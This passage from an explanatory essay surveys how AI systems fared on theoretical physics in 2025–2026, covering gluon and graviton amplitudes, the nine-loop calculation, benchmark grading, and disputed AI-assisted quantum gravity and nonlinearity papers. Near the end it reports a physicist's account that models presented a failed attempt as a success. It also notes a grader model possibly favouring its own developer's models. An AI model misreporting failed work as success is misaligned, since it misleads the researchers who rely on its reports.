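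A method that Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982 gives an idea of how this is possible. It assigns the two heaviest weights to opposite pans, replaces them with a single weight equal to their difference, and repeats until one weight is left. With weights of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the first step replaces 8 and 7 with 1, and the next replaces 6 and 5 with another 1. That leaves 4, 1 and 1, which become 3 and 1, and finally 2, so the pans differ by 2. The method missed the perfect balance, 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4, but it got close in four steps, and a billion weights would take only about a billion steps.

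NP-hardness does not rule this out, because it concerns the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method works for every set of weights, but one may work for nearly all the sets that come up in practice. Bao and colleagues found that the average case is easy in this sense for some kinds of landscape.

The real landscape may still be hard to search despite their success. With a billion random weights, so many divisions nearly balance that a method can miss almost all of them and still find one. With 400 weights there are only about 10¹²⁰ divisions, so perhaps one balances to one part in 10¹²⁰, and a quick method would almost certainly miss it. String theorists usually count hundreds of choices, not a billion. A search would also have to match our universe's particles and forces as well as Λ.

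All this assumes string theory is right and its landscape exists. Even then, physicists might learn something about Λ without finding our universe in the landscape. In 1987 Steven Weinberg worked out that if Λ were more than a few hundred times the present density of matter, galaxies could not have formed and nobody would be here to measure it. His argument gives a rough range for Λ without a search, though many physicists do not consider it an explanation.

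### What a faster reasoner would gain

Extra speed helps only a little with this kind of search. Someone who tried one combination a second for 80 years could cover every setting of about 9 of the 500 whole numbers. The computer that ran for the age of the universe could cover about 36, and making it a million times faster would raise that only to 42. Speed helps far more when the work grows more slowly with the size of the problem. If the number of steps grows as the cube of the size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem a hundred times larger in the same time.

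A faster reasoner therefore moves the practical limit without removing it, and how far it moves depends on the problem. This gives the practical reading some support, because a machine could surely finish some calculations that people could not finish in any realistic time. But physicists need a non-human mind only for questions that are beyond humans, that an algorithm could answer in the time available, and for which the evidence exists. Nobody has shown that quantum gravity or dark energy is such a question. The undecidability results don't put a theory of quantum gravity out of reach of either people or machines. But if Λ is an accident of where we happen to be in the landscape, people and machines might both fail to find our universe there.

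Bao and colleagues used a better method, devised by people, to succeed on a search that would have been hopeless for any computer trying combinations one at a time, however fast. For problems like this, a non-human mind would be useful mainly if it had better ideas.

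## How well does AI now solve well-posed problems in theoretical physics?

In 2026 the leading AI systems became very good at solving well-posed problems, where someone has already fixed the theory, the question and the form of the answer. A few of the problems they solved had held up specialists for years. It is easier to measure how AI systems do on such problems than whether they have better ideas than people, which nobody has a good way to measure.

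### Guessing a formula from a few cases

Strominger chose the gluon problem to take to OpenAI because his group could state it clearly but not finish it. A gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. Textbooks give a short argument that if one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity, the scattering amplitude is zero at tree level (the first approximation, which ignores loops).

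The argument relies on physicists being free to choose part of each gluon's polarization vector. Every term in the tree-level amplitude contains a product of two of these vectors, and with only one negative gluon, a suitable choice makes all such products vanish. But the choice involves dividing by a number that measures how far apart two gluons' directions are. Strominger and his colleagues studied the half-collinear regime, an alignment in which that number is zero and the argument fails. Real gluons in ordinary spacetime can't line up this way. The alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so the result is of mathematical interest and no accelerator will test it.

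OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the resulting expressions were very long. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. Ordinary gluon collisions have 4 tree diagrams for four gluons, 220 for six and more than ten million for ten. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available paid model, greatly shortened the expressions, found a pattern in them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

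The authors showed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds the amplitude for many particles from amplitudes for fewer. They also checked it against the soft theorem, under which the amplitude must become the amplitude without one gluon, multiplied by a known factor, as that gluon's energy falls to zero.

*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gives a careful account of who did what, crediting the model with the simplification and the guess, and the physicists with knowing where to look. Earlier papers by Edward Witten and others had observed that these amplitudes might survive at special momenta.

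The group had tried the same expressions on ChatGPT the previous spring and got nowhere. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that he could not say whether they would have found a trick the next day or never, but the history of the subject suggests that they could have guessed the formula without AI. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-line formula for a different family of gluon amplitudes, also from cases with up to six gluons. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later, whereas the AI's proof took 12 hours.

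Nineteen days after the gluon announcement, the same five authors released a similar result for gravitons. They had given GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes in gravity. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the model solved the problem with a tool that surprised them, the directed matrix-tree theorem, and drafted the paper. The theorem uses a single determinant to replace a sum over all the ways of joining a set of points into a branching tree. There are 100 million such trees for ten points, but the determinant takes only a few hundred multiplications. Checking and writing up took much of the time between the two papers.

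OpenAI rightly calls the graviton paper "a small step" towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. The formulas hold only at tree level, where the calculation contains nothing beyond Einstein's classical equations. The infinities that make gravity so hard to quantize appear only in calculations that include loops. The formulas also require the same impossible alignment of momenta. Their link to quantum gravity is a symmetry that Roger Penrose found in classical gravity about fifty years ago. Many theorists expect it to matter in the quantum theory too, and the paper shows how it acts on gravitons in the simplest case.

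### Following a long recipe

Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to research scattering amplitudes, wanted to see AI complete a calculation that physicists knew how to do in principle but lacked the resources to carry out, because that would be harder to dismiss as a lucky idea. In August 2026 he challenged AI companies on his blog to tackle one of his old field's outstanding problems. His suggestions included the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of gluons that physicists use as a testing ground but that does not describe our universe. Von Hippel (2026) reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Anthropic's model Claude met the challenge within a month.

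Each loop adds a finer correction and makes the calculation far longer. Predictions for real experiments have reached five loops at most, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*, and the record in the simplified theory was eight. Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his colleagues set that record in 2023.

Dixon's group avoids adding up diagrams by using a method called the bootstrap. The method starts with a list of all the functions that could appear in the answer, each multiplied by an unknown number, and then uses physical requirements to fix the numbers. In a much simpler case, suppose the answer must have the form a + bx + cx². If it has to vanish at x = 0, then a = 0. If it has to stay the same when x is replaced by 1 − x, then c = −b. If it has to behave like x when x is small, then b = 1, so the answer is x − x².

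Claude reached nine loops by two separate routes. It used the direct bootstrap, and it also solved an easier problem and used a known symmetry to translate the result into the amplitude. The easier problem still had 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory, so Claude used the symmetry to guess part of the answer, which left 76,000. It solved for those in exact whole-number arithmetic. On one slice of the possible momenta, the nine-loop amplitude has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

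In *Some HEP-TH News*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, quotes the instructions Anthropic's staff gave Claude. They first asked which problem it was most likely to manage, then asked for the "Six-particle (hexagon) amplitude in planar N=4 SYM at nine loops" without suggesting a method. After that they mostly told it to keep going. ITHome reports that each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at public prices, nearly all of it for running the language model. For the direct route, the calculations themselves cost about $100, the price of renting 96 processors for a week.

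Dixon received the result on 1 September and took two weeks to confirm it. He and his team had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023. He noted that Claude had relied on methods he and his collaborators had developed, and *Some HEP-TH News* likewise finds nothing new in the technique. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a follow-up on his blog 4gravitons, von Hippel says the problem had a clear recipe that physicists had refined over several papers. He had expected the recipe to need far more computing power than it did, and thought someone would have to invent a way around that.

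Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article, and he has not seen the logs of Claude's work. This matters less because only the claim that Claude worked almost unaided depends on Anthropic's honesty, while Dixon's check does not. Other physicists can test that claim because the model Anthropic used, Claude Fable 5.1 according to ITHome, has been publicly available since 1 September.

*Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026) describes another result of this sort, from Anthropic in November 2026. The result answers a question from 2003 about AdS/CFT, a correspondence between gravity in a universe with a negative cosmological constant and a quantum theory without gravity on that universe's boundary. When such a universe gets hot enough, a black hole replaces a gas of particles. In the boundary theory, which is again N = 4 super Yang–Mills, this corresponds to a change from a phase in which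 particles are confined to one in which they move freely. Physicists knew that this change is abrupt, like water boiling, when the particles interact strongly, but not whether it is still abrupt when they interact weakly.

The answer depends on the sign of one number. Let u be zero when the particles are confined and larger the freer they are. Near the transition, the system settles wherever the quantity

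F(u) = au² + bu⁴

is lowest, and a falls from positive to negative as the temperature rises. If b is positive, the lowest point stays at u = 0 until a drops below zero and then slides away smoothly. If b is negative, the curve climbs from u = 0 to a hump and comes down again on the far side even while a is still positive, so the system can jump from one side to the other. An internal Anthropic model found that b = −1.481 × 10⁻³λ², where λ is the strength of the interaction, so the change is abrupt. In the gravitational description, the near side of the hump is the gas of particles, the top is a small unstable black hole, and the far side is a large stable one.

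Finding b took a three-loop calculation, which several copies of Claude did in pieces while another model coordinated them. The approach was again familiar, since Ofer Aharony and colleagues had found the same coefficient for a simpler theory in 2005. Independent programs agreed on nearly all the pieces. A few coefficients came from only one method, but the paper estimates that an error there would not change the sign, which is all that matters. The result had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic released it. It does not show that the change stays abrupt at every strength in between, and it concerns a universe whose cosmological constant has the opposite sign to ours.

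### An open problem with an expert in charge

A bigger claim than any of these appeared in October 2026. Physicists have no exact definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, so they define it by a series of approximations. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) offers a candidate for an exact definition. Nathaniel Craig works at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and is also affiliated with OpenAI.

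The usual way to define such a theory exactly is to replace spacetime with a grid of points a distance a apart. This works well for the strong force, but the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and grids tend to mix the two. The trouble starts because the simplest grid equation for a massless particle replaces the momentum p with

sin(ap)/a

That is almost equal to p when p is small, as it should be. But the sine is zero at ap = π as well as at ap = 0, so each direction doubles the number of particles, and a four-dimensional grid has 16 instead of one. Kenneth Wilson got rid of the other 15 by adding a term proportional to 1 − cos(ap), which is zero for the wanted particle and makes the unwanted ones very heavy. Unfortunately, Wilson's term also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles.

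Physicists later found a grid equation that keeps the two apart, but with it, what counts as a left-handed particle depends on the force fields. They then have to choose an angle for every arrangement of the fields, and this angle enters the calculation of probabilities. It must vary smoothly, respect the symmetries of the theory and be consistent around any closed loop of changes in the fields. Martin Lüscher found a way to choose the angle for forces like electromagnetism. His method gradually shrinks the fields to zero, which can break down for the weak and strong forces. Craig instead keeps the fields and refines the grid, building the angle from the differences between each grid and the next finer one.

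If the proof holds up, Craig has solved a problem that some sixty earlier papers he cites approached in other ways. The paper runs to more than a hundred pages, so checking it will take time. It is weaker evidence about AI than the nine-loop result, because it is hard to tell how much of the central idea came from a machine. Craig is the only author, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among cases where experts used AI agents in their own research, while it counts the nine-loop calculation as autonomous.

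### How often does it work?

These successes are weak evidence of how well AI would do on a physicist's routine problems. Strominger chose his problem carefully, Claude helped choose the one it worked on, and companies have no reason to publicize the problems their models fail to solve. Measuring a success rate requires choosing a set of problems before testing the AI, then counting how many it solves.

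Chandra and colleagues did this with the 50-problem test on which GPT-6 Astra scored so well. They asked experts in fields from fluid flow to black holes for the hardest problems they could think of, with answers that are easy to check, difficult to guess and absent from the literature. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to alter the answer. One problem adapts a published calculation of how long a black hole takes to start releasing its information, changing the spacetime from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to redo the work, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

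Five AI agents attempted each problem without hints, once with web access and once without. They had eight hours for most problems and could write and run their own programs.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
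| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 (list price) |

The weaker agents made mistakes that an expert would have noticed. On the black-hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. No other agent solved the problem that Astra missed with web access. The agents were shown a curve and had to find the differential equation that produced it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording. Without web access, Astra failed on three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible.

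Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. This is impressive, but it also shows a gap in the method. The disagreements drew attention to the experts' mistakes, so nobody would have looked for a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made.

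Each agent attempted each problem only once. An agent with a true success rate of 92 percent would still solve at least 49 of 50 problems about one time in twelve, so the difference between Astra and Opus may be luck. The small differences between working with and without the web may be luck too. Even without the web, the agents could solve problems whose notation a person would have had to look up. Some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that the answers leaked to the models that way.

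The grading covers only the final number, so an agent could have reached it by a bad argument. More importantly, contributors kept their significant open problems for their own papers, as Chandra and colleagues had advised them to. The remaining problems were what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, which need known techniques and great care but little originality. Before a physicist can do such a calculation, someone has to build a theory, think of a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues suspect that these earlier steps are why the agents have not yet produced a breakthrough.

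### Why earlier tests gave lower scores

Published tests in the summer of 2026 made AI models look much worse at physics than physicists who used them in their work repeatedly reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored only 32 percent on CritPt, a set of research-level problems by physicists. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Yale, tried to explain the discrepancy in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They had faculty and graduate researchers go through six well-known tests in their own specialties and look for the source of each apparent mistake.

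When an answer was marked wrong, the test was often at fault. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol gave P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program compared how the two were written and gave no marks. Other questions had wrong official answers or lacked information needed to solve them. Across three tests with questions from public sources, the reviewers examined 152 apparent failures and attributed four to the model's errors.

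The correction was largest for some of the simplest tests. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13 to 95 percent on PRISM-Physics, a collection of advanced exercises, and rose to 87.5 percent on CritPt. The first CritPt score covers 70 problems, while the second covers the 54 that the reviewers kept out of the 56 they had the time and expertise to examine. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions and worked out their own. The model already scored 83 percent on those 56 problems with their original wording, so most of the improvement came from marking the same questions differently.

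Their figures for some other tests are probably a little generous. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 47 to 79 percent while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 of the dropped questions, removing them would by itself raise the score to about 82 percent. Dropping broken questions is reasonable, but to save effort the reviewers examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any broken question that the model happened to get "right".

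Even with some allowance for this, the low scores made it look as if AI systems struggled with physics they could mostly do. Without the corrections, Astra's 98 percent would also look like a sudden leap, when GPT-5.6 Sol was already doing well on similar problems.

### Quick calculations and the three readings

This is strong evidence for the weak reading in the part of physics that consists of calculation. Dixon's group had wanted the nine-loop amplitude since 2023, and Claude calculated it in a few days. Work that would take an expert a day now costs less than a cup of coffee, and physicists can run many such calculations at once.

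It is much less clear that people would have been stuck without AI. In September 2026, Song He and two colleagues in China released the core data for the same amplitude at nine loops. ITHome reports that they built the framework themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints. Von Hippel says on 4gravitons that they got most of the result with far less help from AI than Anthropic's team had. Experts had already solved the problems in TheoPhysEval, so those problems are no evidence that people would be stuck without AI.

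The best support for the practical reading is the range of the agents' knowledge. Chandra and colleagues do not believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and Astra solved almost all of them. This matters if physics is slowing down because each generation has more to learn. Alex Lupsasca, the OpenAI physicist who invited Strominger, told the Harvard Gazette that he had been stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars. ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo. Someone might have found that identity eventually, but a problem that needed several such finds from different fields could stay unsolved for a very long time.

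These results do not support the strict reading. Dixon could confirm the nine-loop amplitude, Strominger's group could follow the gluon proof, and the experts who had made mistakes could see them when they looked again.

Von Hippel doubts that technical skill of this kind would solve quantum gravity. On 4gravitons he calls it a question of "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning that physicists disagree about which unwelcome assumptions to accept. That fairly describes the choice between string theory and its rivals, but these theories still have mathematical gaps. An AI that is very good at calculation could help close them, but somebody first has to find the exact question whose answer would do so.

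Current systems need help finding good questions. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, let Claude look for problems that suited it. It found links between his calculations and a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these links were correct but not very interesting scientifically at first, and that he had to bring in specialists to steer the work towards questions their fields cared about.

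## Has AI produced a new physical theory?

By late November 2026, AI had not produced a theory of quantum gravity or dark energy that physicists accept. The best agents had solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, but the researchers knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working on its own. The strongest candidate for a new theory is one that Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. The most serious objections to it concern particular steps in its argument.

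### Gravity on a cone of light

Chandrasekaran tries to quantize a region of spacetime rather than the whole universe at once. The region lies between two events, one after the other, and physicists call it a causal diamond. A flash of light at the first event would spread out as a growing sphere, and a second sphere of light would shrink until it reached the later event. Each sphere traces out a cone in spacetime. The two cones enclose the diamond, and the surface where they cross is its corner.

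He works on the cones because Einstein's equations are simpler there. Nobody can choose the starting state of a gravitational field freely, because some of the equations, called constraints, restrict it. On an ordinary slice of space the constraints are hard to solve. Along a ray of light, the main one is

d²r/dλ² = −½σ²r

Here r is the width of a thin bundle of rays, λ measures progress along it, and σ measures how strongly gravitational waves distort its shape. Once someone chooses σ along the ray, and r and its slope at one point, the equation gives r everywhere else. Chandrasekaran therefore quantizes the freely chosen data and leaves the rest to follow. Quantizing here means replacing ordinary numbers with quantities for which the order of multiplication matters, as it does for a particle's position and momentum:

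xp − px = iħ

Without a fixed background spacetime, he also needs a way to specify where and when something happens. He uses a light ray as a clock, whose reading is the value of λ when the ray reaches the corner. The right-hand side of the first equation is never positive, so gravitational waves always focus light, which changes the clock's reading. Limiting the reading therefore limits how much gravitational radiation the diamond can contain. Chandrasekaran uses this to argue that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. He describes larger regions by joining diamonds and adding up the contributions of every state on their shared boundary.

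### Finite answers and black holes

The usual expansion in powers of Newton's constant G gives one infinity after another, but Chandrasekaran claims that the sums are finite if one keeps G at its actual value instead of expanding. To check this, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and vanish on a light cone. He gets a finite formula, but the same calculation gives infinity if he expands in powers of G first.

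A simple integral, which has nothing to do with gravity, shows how this can happen:

∫₀^∞ dx / [(1 + x)(1 + gx)] = ln(1/g) / (1 − g)

For g = 0.01 the answer is about 4.65, and it is finite for any g between 0 and 1. But if you expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/(1 + x), which is infinite, and the later terms diverge faster. The infinities of quantum gravity might likewise come from the expansion and not from Einstein's theory. Physicists have long hoped so, including those who work on loop quantum gravity, but one finite amplitude does not show that they are right.

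Chandrasekaran also derives the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic arrangements would look like the same black hole from outside. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s that it should be a quarter of the surface area in Planck units:

S = A / (4ℓ_P²)

For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, this is about 10⁷⁷. He recovers this formula and a small correction proportional to the logarithm of the area. Matching the correction is a test that a theory can fail, because Ashoke Sen calculated it in 2012 by a different method and found that loop quantum gravity seemed to give another value. But the correction depends only on low-energy physics, so any theory that agrees with general relativity at low energies should reproduce it, whatever the theory implies about the Planck scale. Chandrasekaran claims this agreement too, and derives Einstein's equations,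 with their first quantum corrections, as the low-energy limit of his theory.

The theory describes only empty spacetime, so it cannot explain the mass of the electron or why the zero-point energy of other fields does not produce an enormous Λ. It also makes no prediction that anyone can currently measure, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* (2026). One step, about the existence of states inside the diamond, is heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven, according to a footnote.

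Five days before the preprint appeared, Farmer wrote in Science 2.0 that a responsible announcement would describe a newly proposed theory that agrees with known physics and that experiments could test. Chandrasekaran has proposed a theory, but specialists dispute whether it agrees with known physics, and so far there is nothing to test.

### What the specialists objected to

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied within a day. He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but thinks Chandrasekaran's general approach, canonical quantization, works backwards. Physicists who use it start with a classical theory, turn its quantities into quantum ones and hope the result makes sense. But xp and px, which are the same in a classical formula, differ by iħ in quantum theory, so physicists have to choose between them, and different choices can lead to different theories. None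 of these theories is guaranteed to look like general relativity at large scales, either.

Oppenheim thinks the classical part of the paper is sound, including the solution of the constraints on light cones. But the constraints can be solved in more than one way, and he expects the quantum theory to depend on the choice. He also sees good reasons to think that solving the constraints before quantizing gives a different theory from quantizing first, and Chandrasekaran does not check whether it does.

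Oppenheim proposes three quick tests for any theory of quantum gravity, and thinks this one fails them all. One test is whether the theory derives a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states. Chandrasekaran does not count them, and his derivation relies on the claim that a region has finitely many states. Oppenheim says the proof of that claim is circular because it assumes that a certain sum over states is finite. The heuristic step in the footnote concerns the same part of the argument, so that part probably needs the most work.

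A theory should also give the same physics whatever coordinates one uses to label events. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies his axioms. Chandrasekaran claims in an appendix that his formulation of gravity does. They evidently disagree about what the appendix proves, and other specialists will need time to decide who is right. The last test is whether the theory reduces to general relativity. Oppenheim objects that the derivation uses a Hamiltonian (the quantity that governs change over time) that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

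To be more certain, Oppenheim had a swarm of Claude agents list the known obstacles to canonical quantization and check the paper against each one. Of the 21 obstacles they found, by their count, the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim admits that he has not checked every detail, so the count is weaker evidence than his own objections, which are specific enough for Chandrasekaran to answer.

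Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, is harsher but much less specific. In the comments under his post, he calls the preprint worthless slop. When a reader objects that it is clearly written and explains its ideas, he answers that he has seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail and sees no reason to spend time on this one. That is a fair way to decide what to read, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. He would rather wait for a short paper that clearly explains one new idea.

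Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist who writes about AI, was kinder. According to Rzeczpospolita, he thinks the paper contains work that would once have taken years, and that before AI it would have caused less excitement and been criticized less fiercely. He called it an interesting project and suggested waiting for the next 400 million tokens. In the same article, Farmer says the results overlap with many published ideas.

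### Whose theory is it?

The 400 million tokens are the words and pieces of words that Astra processed during the project, enough to fill about 3,000 books. According to Exame, the model helped with some of the calculations and proofs, and OpenAI provided the computing power. Chandrasekaran seems to have set the direction of the work himself. He had been publishing on gravity at surfaces traced by light since 2018, and in 2022 he, Edward Witten and two colleagues worked out the algebra of observables for a region of an expanding universe. The new paper extends this research. If it is right, it will be a human theory that AI helped to complete, probably years sooner than its author could have alone.

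Both sides have something at stake. Chandrasekaran works for OpenAI, though the paper's title page gives only his Stanford affiliation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, both shared the paper. Oppenheim has a rival theory in which gravity stays classical but has a random element. If he is right, physicists should not be quantizing gravity. His theory has its own critics, including Carlo Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, who has a bet against it (Oppenheim 2026, *Postquantum gravity*). Still, Oppenheim's main objections do not depend on his theory. Physicists who believe that gravity is quantum have struggled with the same obstacles since the 1980s.

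OpenAI made a larger claim in October 2026, when it announced that its models had proved the existence of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". A group of outside experts kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while they checked the proof. It uses SU(5), a type of theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to combine the three forces other than gravity. Woit points out that the manuscript's version has no Higgs field, which in nature gives the electron its mass and makes the weak force short-ranged. A theory without this field may be mathematically interesting, but it does not describe our universe and so cannot complete the Standard Model.

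Craig's proposed exact definition of the Standard Model is more substantial, but it isn't a new theory either, since it tries to make an existing one precise. *AI and Chiral Fermions* (Woit, 2026) quotes Craig's unusually clear account of who did what. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's method and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written a paper on this kind of theory before. AI supplied specialist skills to a physicist from a neighbouring field, who still had to recognize that the problem mattered.

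### When the main idea came from GPT-5

A physicist chose the approach in both of those papers. In December 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article appeared in Physics Letters B, a peer-reviewed journal.

Hsu's paper concerns linearity, a basic feature of quantum mechanics. The rule for how a quantum state changes, the Hamiltonian, does not depend on the state itself. If a particle is in a superposition of two places, each part evolves as if the other were not there. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg tried letting the rule depend on the state, but Nicolas Gisin soon showed that this would allow faster-than-light signals. In 2021 David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a version they believed would avoid this problem. Hsu wanted a general test that could rule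 such theories out.

GPT-5 suggested starting from an approach that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed in the 1940s. Observers who move differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways. Imagine pushing one slice slightly forwards at a point x and then at a distant point y. The result should be the same in the opposite order, which in ordinary quantum theory requires

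H(x)H(y) = H(y)H(x)

A push at x changes the state, so if the rule depends on the state, the push may also change the rule at y. The model worked out the extra terms this produces, and the paper's test is whether everything cancels.

Kajuri (2025) writes in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu gave the model a fairly big hint by telling it to consider the quantum state of the whole field. Kajuri still thought the idea was neat and apparently new, and would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with it.

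The test was meant to detect nonlinear theories, but Oppenheim (2025), in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, found that it detects nonlocal ones, in which what happens at one point depends directly on conditions elsewhere. A linear theory can therefore fail if it is nonlocal, and a nonlinear one can pass if it is local. Kajuri found this pattern in the three nonlinear theories in the paper. Two are nonlocal in a certain sense and fail. The third seems to pass, though it resembles Weinberg's original theory, which physicists had already ruled out. The paper argues that it should fail too, but Kajuri found the proof inconclusive and suspected that the claim was false.

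Kajuri also found a problem with the starting point. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the step-by-step evolution in Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach generally breaks down for arbitrary slices in more than two dimensions. Over a hundred later papers cite their result, but GPT-5 did not connect it to the problem. Hsu replied that they showed only that many small steps may not add up to a consistent whole, whereas his test concerns the individual steps. This is a reasonable defence of the approach, but it does not resolve the mismatch between nonlocal and nonlinear. Kajuri still thinks the test could be useful against theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's.

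The mistake got past several checks. Hsu had used one model to propose ideas and another to criticize them until the two agreed, and the journal's referees then accepted the paper. Oppenheim also missed the mistake at first. He wrote that the mathematics was probably right but that physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and noticed only on a closer look that the test was for something else. When he gave the paper to other models, Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough and GPT-5.1 correctly said it contributed nothing new, but neither pointed out that the test did not match the question.

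In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit (2025) took the episode as a sign that plausible but worthless papers would soon overwhelm the field. He also noted that Hsu had become an AI entrepreneur, with a reason to promote the idea that AI can do theoretical physics. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist and science commentator, commented on his post that "nonsense" was a harsh word for the paper. She had found that OpenAI's models had become good at physics within a year, though they still lacked originality. Both were judging GPT-5 and its contemporaries, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

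### Grading answers that nobody knows

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 open problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Seven AI models had up to 12 hours on each problem, without internet access. Since nobody has the correct answers, four AI models graded the attempts. On average, the graders judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved 14.0 percent of the problems, about twice as many as any other model.

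One of its successes concerns ice. Each water molecule in ice has four neighbours, and there is one hydrogen atom on each link, closer to one end or the other. Every molecule must have exactly two hydrogens close to it. In 1935 Linus Pauling estimated how many arrangements obey this rule. N molecules have 2N links, which gives 4ᴺ arrangements if one ignores the rule. The four links around a molecule can be set in 16 ways, and 6 of these obey the rule. If the molecules were independent of each other, the number of allowed arrangements would be

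4ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

They aren't quite independent, so the estimate is slightly off. The open problem is whether the error in the entropy disappears as the number of neighbours grows, however large the network is. Other models proved special cases or reduced the problem to steps they could not prove. Astra found a limit on the error that does not depend on the size of the network, and all four graders accepted its proof.

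Without reference answers, the grades measure only whether other models found an argument convincing. The graders disagreed, crediting Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. Language models learn from much the same texts and may overlook the same mistakes, as the models did with Hsu's paper. They may also favour models from the same developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only grader from OpenAI, gave both OpenAI models higher scores than any other grader did, and gave each of the five competing models its lowest score. It may instead be better at spotting bad proofs by weaker models, but the grades alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

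The ranking is more reliable than the percentage, since Astra came first with every grader. If the 14 percent held up, it would be remarkable, because a model would have settled around a dozen questions from the research literature, each in half a day or less. Human specialists still need to check those solutions. Li and colleagues also chose problems whose solutions are relatively easy to check, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could construct a theory of gravity, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to calculate.

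### Is the missing ingredient taste?

Physicists often call the ability to make such decisions "taste", a sense, before anyone knows the answer, of which questions are worth asking and which approaches are worth continuing. Oppenheim thought that GPT-5 lacked it. A physicist with taste would have told Hsu that others had answered the question decades ago, and asked what he still hoped to learn. This fits Chandra and colleagues' suspicion that agents haven't produced breakthroughs because the calculations they do so well come late in research.

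Taste also includes knowing when to change direction. Kevin Driscoll, who commented on Woit's post, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to answer small questions left over from his thesis. He found that they worked through one familiar method after another, rarely tried anything new, and finally presented a failed attempt as a success. This is one person's experience with 2025 models, but it fits what happened with Hsu's paper.

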